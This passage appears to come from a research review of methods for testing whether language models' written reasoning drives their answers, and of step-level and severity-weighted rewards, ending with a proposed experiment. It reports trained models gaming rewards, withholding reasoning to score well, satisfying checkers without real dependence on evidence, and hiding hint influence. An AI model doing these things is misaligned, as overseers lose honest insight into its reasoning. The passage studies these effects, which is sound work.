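To test whether a reader could derive the answer from the reasoning, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues deleted the answer and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. A solution scored 1 if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise.

D would probably score 1, because its working leads to √289 either way. C might score 0 even though its working is complete. The working alone leads to 19 m, but when GPT-4o-mini sees the question, it might notice the false rule and answer 17 m. So the measure doesn't test whether the working is valid, though errors can affect the score.

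Changes in these scores followed changes in accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.57. But the scores still fell on 63 per cent of the tasks where accuracy rose by less than 50 percentage points.

Giving the model worked explanations first greatly raised both scores. Without them, it ended with a dependence score of about 0.05 and a recovery score below 0.1. With 64 explanations, it ended with a dependence score of about 0.4 and a recovery score of about 0.65.

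### Inserting a mistake

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took solutions with right answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model can silently carry on as if the step were correct, point out the error and fix it, or follow the error to a wrong answer. The table shows what Gemma-2-9B, an older open model, did.

| Test | Usual accuracy | Ignored the error silently | Pointed it out | Followed it |
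|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary-school maths) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model followed its text more often on harder tasks. On one set of multistep arithmetic problems, changing numbers in the text led it to a wrong answer 64.5 per cent of the time, about 16 times as often as on GSM8K. This complicates any comparison of rewards. If one reward produces a more capable model, the test problems will be easier for that model, and its answers may seem to depend less on the text for that reason alone.

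Jia and Mu attribute 98.8 per cent of the variation they could explain to the difficulty of the task and 0.8 per cent to the type of change. This doesn't show that slips and conceptual errors have the same effect, because few of the study's "conceptual" changes resemble a false general rule like C's. They included confidently asserting a wrong answer and adding a misleading analogy.

Whether an AI judge classifies a continuation as ignoring an error or correcting it also depends heavily on the judge's prompt. When the researchers tried four prompts on the continuations without a wrong answer, the share labelled as silent ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent. Two people who independently classified 500 continuations, including those with wrong answers, agreed on 97.4 per cent of them.

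A model that ignores an inserted arithmetic error may be correcting it. Suppose a tester changes A's 64 to 54. A model that writes "100 − 36 is 64, not 54" has read the text and checked it. A model that continues with 64 without comment may have redone the subtraction or remembered the answer. Inserting a false rule is a different test, because the model can't fix the rule by redoing one calculation. If a tester combines the results of both tests, a model that checks its arithmetic can look unfaithful.

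How often a model recovers from an inserted error also depends on the kind of error. Yee and colleagues tested three older models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B), and all three recovered more often when a number was 101 too high than when it was 1 too high. GPT-4 recovered most often when it could look up the correct number earlier in the text, and least often when the wrong number had already appeared twice. All the inserted errors were numerical, so the study can't show how models treat false rules.

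Testers should therefore plant slips and conceptual errors separately, at the same points in the solution, and let both spread equally far through the later steps. They could use a prompt from *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) to have a model plant a named type of error in a passage, update the later calculations to match and make sure that the final answer changes. Testers would have to plant D's rule in a problem like the 13 m ladder, because it doesn't change the answer to the 10 m ladder problem.

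Planted errors may also exaggerate how often models correct themselves silently. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models silently correcting their own mistakes and found no evidence of it except on questions the models had probably seen in training.

### Scrambling the steps

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, keep every reasoning step and change only the order. Deleting text or inserting mistakes changes the information in the reasoning.

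1. They split the reasoning at line breaks.
2. They put the lines into two random orders, both well away from the original one.
3. A frozen copy of the starting model calculates how likely the original answer is after the original text and after each scrambled one.

score = log-probability of the answer after the original text − average log-probability after the scrambled texts

A high score means that the answer becomes less likely when the steps are out of order.

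The researchers present the scrambling score as a cleaner measure of whether the reasoning produces the answer. To test it, they added a sentence that gives away the answer and varied where in the text it appeared. The scrambling score ranged only from 0.07 to 0.12, while a cutting score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 and an inserted-mistake score from 0.36 to 0.54. But the scrambling scores were also much smaller, and they varied more in proportion than the inserted-mistake scores did. The highest scrambling score was about 1.7 times the lowest, compared with 1.5 times for inserted mistakes.

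A more basic problem is that the score comes from a frozen copy of the starting model, not from the model in training. It depends only on the text and how that copy reads it, so the two versions of D would get the same score. The score may be a useful sign of orderly reasoning, but it can't detect that a model remembered the answer if the derivation it wrote is well ordered.

### When the measure becomes the reward

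Yu, Chen and colleagues also used each measure as a reward. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two types of puzzle, rewarding right answers and giving solutions with right answers a bonus based on one of the measures. They then tested the models on five new types of puzzle.

| Added reward | Accuracy on new puzzle types | Admitted the influence of a hint |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.0% | 20.2% |
| None (answer only) | 41.8% | 18.8% |
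| Answer changes when the reasoning stops early | 34.2% | 4.8% |
| Dependence score from the 40-task study | 34.2% | 10.7% |
| Answer changes after an inserted mistake | 43.0% | 16.1% |
| Second model can recover the answer | 43.8% | 13.3% |
| Scrambling score | 46.8% | 34.0% |

The two rewards based on cutting the text taught the model to withhold information. They are high when cutting the reasoning at any point changes the answer, so a model can score well by writing very little that points to an answer. The average solution length fell from 1,890 tokens with the answer-only reward to 350 and 316 with these two. Only 27 and 30 per cent of their solutions explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74 per cent under the scrambling reward.

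The inserted-mistake reward discouraged self-correction, because a model that notices and fixes a planted mistake keeps its original answer and so loses the reward. The share of solutions with words such as "wait" or "actually" fell from 18 to 12 per cent. On a number puzzle, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80 to 31 per cent.

The cutting reward lowered accuracy, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that adding the dependence score to the reward didn't. Different test problems may explain the conflict. Yu, Chen and colleagues found that the cutting reward lowered accuracy by only 2 points, from 34.5 to 32.5 per cent, on new examples of the training puzzles, but by 7.6 points on new types of puzzle. The two studies also used different models.

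For the last column of the table, the researchers added hints, such as a claim that a professor favours a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint's influence. It did so more often after training with the scrambling score, in 34.0 per cent of cases. This is not a clear gain in faithfulness, because that model was also the most easily swayed, with a sycophancy score of 0.218 against 0.139 for answer-only training. If those scores are the share of questions on which a hint changed the answer, hints changed the answer without the reasoning mentioning it on roughly 14 per cent of questions after scrambling training and 11 per cent after answer-only training.

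An experiment on severity should therefore use these measures only to test the finished models, and keep them out of the reward.

### Rewarding steps that rest on evidence

In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) call a step "faithful" if it relies only on the evidence needed to answer the question. They trained models to answer questions using several documents, and sometimes removed a necessary document so that the right response was to decline.

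The reward for the whole response depends on the share of questions the starting model got right (*x*) and the share it got wrong (*y*). A right response earns +*y*, a wrong answer earns −*x*, and needlessly declining earns 0. For Llama 3.1 8B on the training dataset, *x* was 0.541 and *y* was 0.328, so a wrong answer lost more than a right response gained.

A second model then checks each step against the evidence. If the response has a positive advantage, supported steps get the full advantage and unsupported steps get only a fraction α of it. If the advantage is negative, unsupported steps get the full penalty and supported steps get only the fraction α of it. The best results came with α = 0.

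Suppose a validity judge replaced the evidence check on the ladder problem, and right answers got a positive advantage and wrong ones a negative advantage. D's equal-steps rule would then earn nothing, but D's correct work on the second triangle would earn full credit. B would lose credit for its subtraction but not for its choice of method. This would remove much of the unfairness of an answer-only reward, but B's slip and C's false rule would still get the same penalty.

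During training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4 to 82.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, while ordinary GRPO produced no meaningful improvement. The table shows the effect on responses, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 80.7% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
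| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO with step credit only | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FaithRL | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Using the step credit without the reward for the whole response lowered Qwen's accuracy by 5 points, so the two parts seem to depend on each other. On two sets of maths problems outside the training data, the share of supported steps rose less, by 6.5 points.

The rise to 82.5 per cent mainly shows that the model learned to satisfy the check used to reward it. It is weak evidence that the model's answers depend on the documents it cites, because a model could already know the answer and then cite the right documents.

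Other step rewards leave the same question open. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) rewarded search agents for using the information they retrieved and for giving answers that their reasoning supported. Scores on those two measures rose by about 14 and 7.7 per cent. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the proof checker Lean to verify parts of a model's reasoning on logic problems, and rewarded valid proofs separately from right answers. Average results improved by 1.83 to 6.39 per cent, depending on the model. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the model used it to choose the answer.

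### A proposed experiment on severity

An experiment with four rewards could isolate the effect of severity. It would train a separate copy of the same model with each reward, keeping the problems, number of attempts and number of training steps the same. The same AI judge would list the errors in every solution and label each one a slip or a conceptual error, even when the reward doesn't use the list.

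| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fail on any error | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Severity-weighted | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Severity-weighted, labels shuffled (average) | 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The severity-weighted reward starts at 1 and subtracts 0.25 for a slip and 0.75 for a conceptual error, with a minimum of 0. For the shuffled version, a program randomly reassigns the labels among all the errors in a batch of solutions. Shuffling preserves the number of errors and of each label, so the amount of reward information stays the same. It removes only the link between each label and its error. The averages in the last row assume that a third of the errors in the batch are slips.

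With the true labels, solution B scores 0.19 above the average of the four solutions, so training would encourage its method. Shuffling the labels puts it 0.15 below, on average. If training with true labels works no better than training with shuffled ones, the benefit can't come from labeling which errors are serious.

Shuffling also makes the reward noisier, which could slow training by itself. A fifth reward that deducts the average, 0.58, for every error would show how much the noise slows training. The experiment should also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it can erase the difference between a slip and a conceptual error. Instead, the rewards should be scaled to a similar spread once, before training starts.

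After training, the researchers would measure five things on new problems.

- Unsound correct answers: two people read solutions with right answers without knowing which reward produced them. A judge that played no part in training reads the same solutions.
- Dependence on the text: the researchers cut the reasoning short, and plant slips and conceptual errors separately, on problems that all the trained models solve about equally often.
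- Omitted steps: the readers count the steps that an argument needs but doesn't contain. Otherwise a model could seem to improve by deleting false rules like D's.
- Length.
- Accuracy: some of the problems should be ones on which common false rules give wrong answers.

Length needs to be measured separately, as a result from Palandye and colleagues shows. They trained a model with a process reward equal to the share of its steps that matched the reference solution. On their 45 test questions, that share fell from 79 per cent before training to 64 per cent after, probably because the trained model wrote so many extra steps.

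### What each hypothesis predicts

| Hypothesis | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity labels improve soundness | True labels lead to fewer unsound correct answers than shuffled labels, mainly through fewer conceptual errors | True labels do no better than shuffled ones |
| Any check of the steps is enough | The three rewards that use the error list do equally well, and better than answer only | True labels do better than shuffled ones, or failing any error does no better than answer only |
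| Graded credit helps the model learn | Both severity-weighted versions lead to higher accuracy than failing any error | Failing any error leads to equal or higher accuracy |
| The model learns to hide its errors | True labels lead to fewer stated false rules but more omitted steps, and the training judge sees more improvement than people do | Omitted steps don't increase, and people confirm the improvement |
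| Sounder reasoning is also more faithful | As unsound answers become rarer, the dependence score rises and the model silently ignores fewer planted errors | Soundness improves but dependence doesn't |

More than one of these could be true. For example, severity labels might reduce conceptual errors and also make the model leave out more steps.

A small experiment could easily find no significant difference between true and shuffled labels even if severity mattered. The researchers should decide in advance on the smallest effect worth having, such as 5 percentage points. They could then reject the severity hypothesis only if the margin of error ruled out an effect of that size.

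### How many solutions the experiment needs

Suppose 20 per cent of right answers are unsound with shuffled labels and 15 per cent with true labels. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each reward needs about this many solutions:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 900

That makes 3,600 solutions for four rewards, or 7,200 readings if two people read each solution. At ten minutes per reading, the audit would take 1,200 hours.

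The number of solutions needed to detect a difference between two rewards depends on how often answers are unsound. In Mang and colleagues' human check, 38 per cent of answers were unsound under one reward and 33 per cent under the other. Detecting that difference would take about 1,400 solutions per reward, and they had 403 and 457.

The formula also assumes that the solutions are independent, but solutions to the same problem tend to share faults. With *m* solutions per problem and a correlation of *r* between them, the number of solutions needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Four solutions per problem and a correlation of 0.3 would raise 900 to about 1,700. Using the same problems for every reward can offset some of this increase, because the researchers can then compare the models problem by problem.

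Differences between training runs are harder to deal with, because two runs with the same reward can produce different models by chance. Suppose the true rate of unsound answers varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Two runs per reward would then not give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, however many solutions were read. With five runs, about 1,800 solutions per reward would be enough if they were otherwise independent. Developers therefore need to repeat the training, which costs more than reading extra solutions from a single run.

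Counting only right answers can skew the comparison in another way. A model that solves more hard problems adds difficult solutions to its sample, and these may contain more faults. The researchers should also report unsound correct answers as a share of all attempts, and compare the models on problems that all of them can solve.

### Parts of the experiment that others have run

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) concluded that feedback on answers was an efficient way to get right answers, but that reducing errors in the steps required feedback on the steps or something close to it.

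*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) compares an all-or-nothing reward with a graded one on software applications, starting from the same model. The all-or-nothing reward raised the pass rate by only 0.15 points, to 27.00 per cent. The graded reward raised it to 33.00 per cent, and using diagnostic feedback to weight individual tokens raised it to 41.25 per cent. This comparison supports the hypothesis about graded credit, but it doesn't test severity or faithfulness.

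By contrast, a small mathematics trial by Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), reported in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, found 31 per cent accuracy with an AI judge that gave partial credit for early steps and 34 per cent with an answer-only reward. They dropped the judge. They ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence against partial credit.

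Their main experiment separated calculation errors from reasoning errors in the training problems rather than in the reward. Some copies of the model had to continue from a flawed first step, and all copies earned rewards only for right answers. On 100 problems that began with a planted error, a copy trained on both kinds of error solved 24 and a copy trained without planted errors solved 19. Training on reasoning errors seemed to help more than training on calculation errors, but 100 problems are too few to establish either difference.

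Xie and colleagues checked 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model and found at least one wrong step in half of those with right answers. They then compared a reward that gives the whole solution one score with a reward that ties each item of the marking scheme to a particular step. On the 2025 AIME, step credit raised the share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong steps from 34.5 per cent under the single score to 46.7 per cent, and cut the share that kept rewriting and rechecking the same steps from 48.1 to 26.5 per cent. A severity-weighted reward might therefore work better if it penalized the faulty step instead of the whole solution, but every arm of the experiment would have to assign credit in the same way.

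Fan and Yoon come closest to testing the effect of severity, because their four severity levels directly affect the reward for medical answers. Repeating their training with those levels shuffled among the items would test whether severity matters in medicine, and could reuse their marking schemes.
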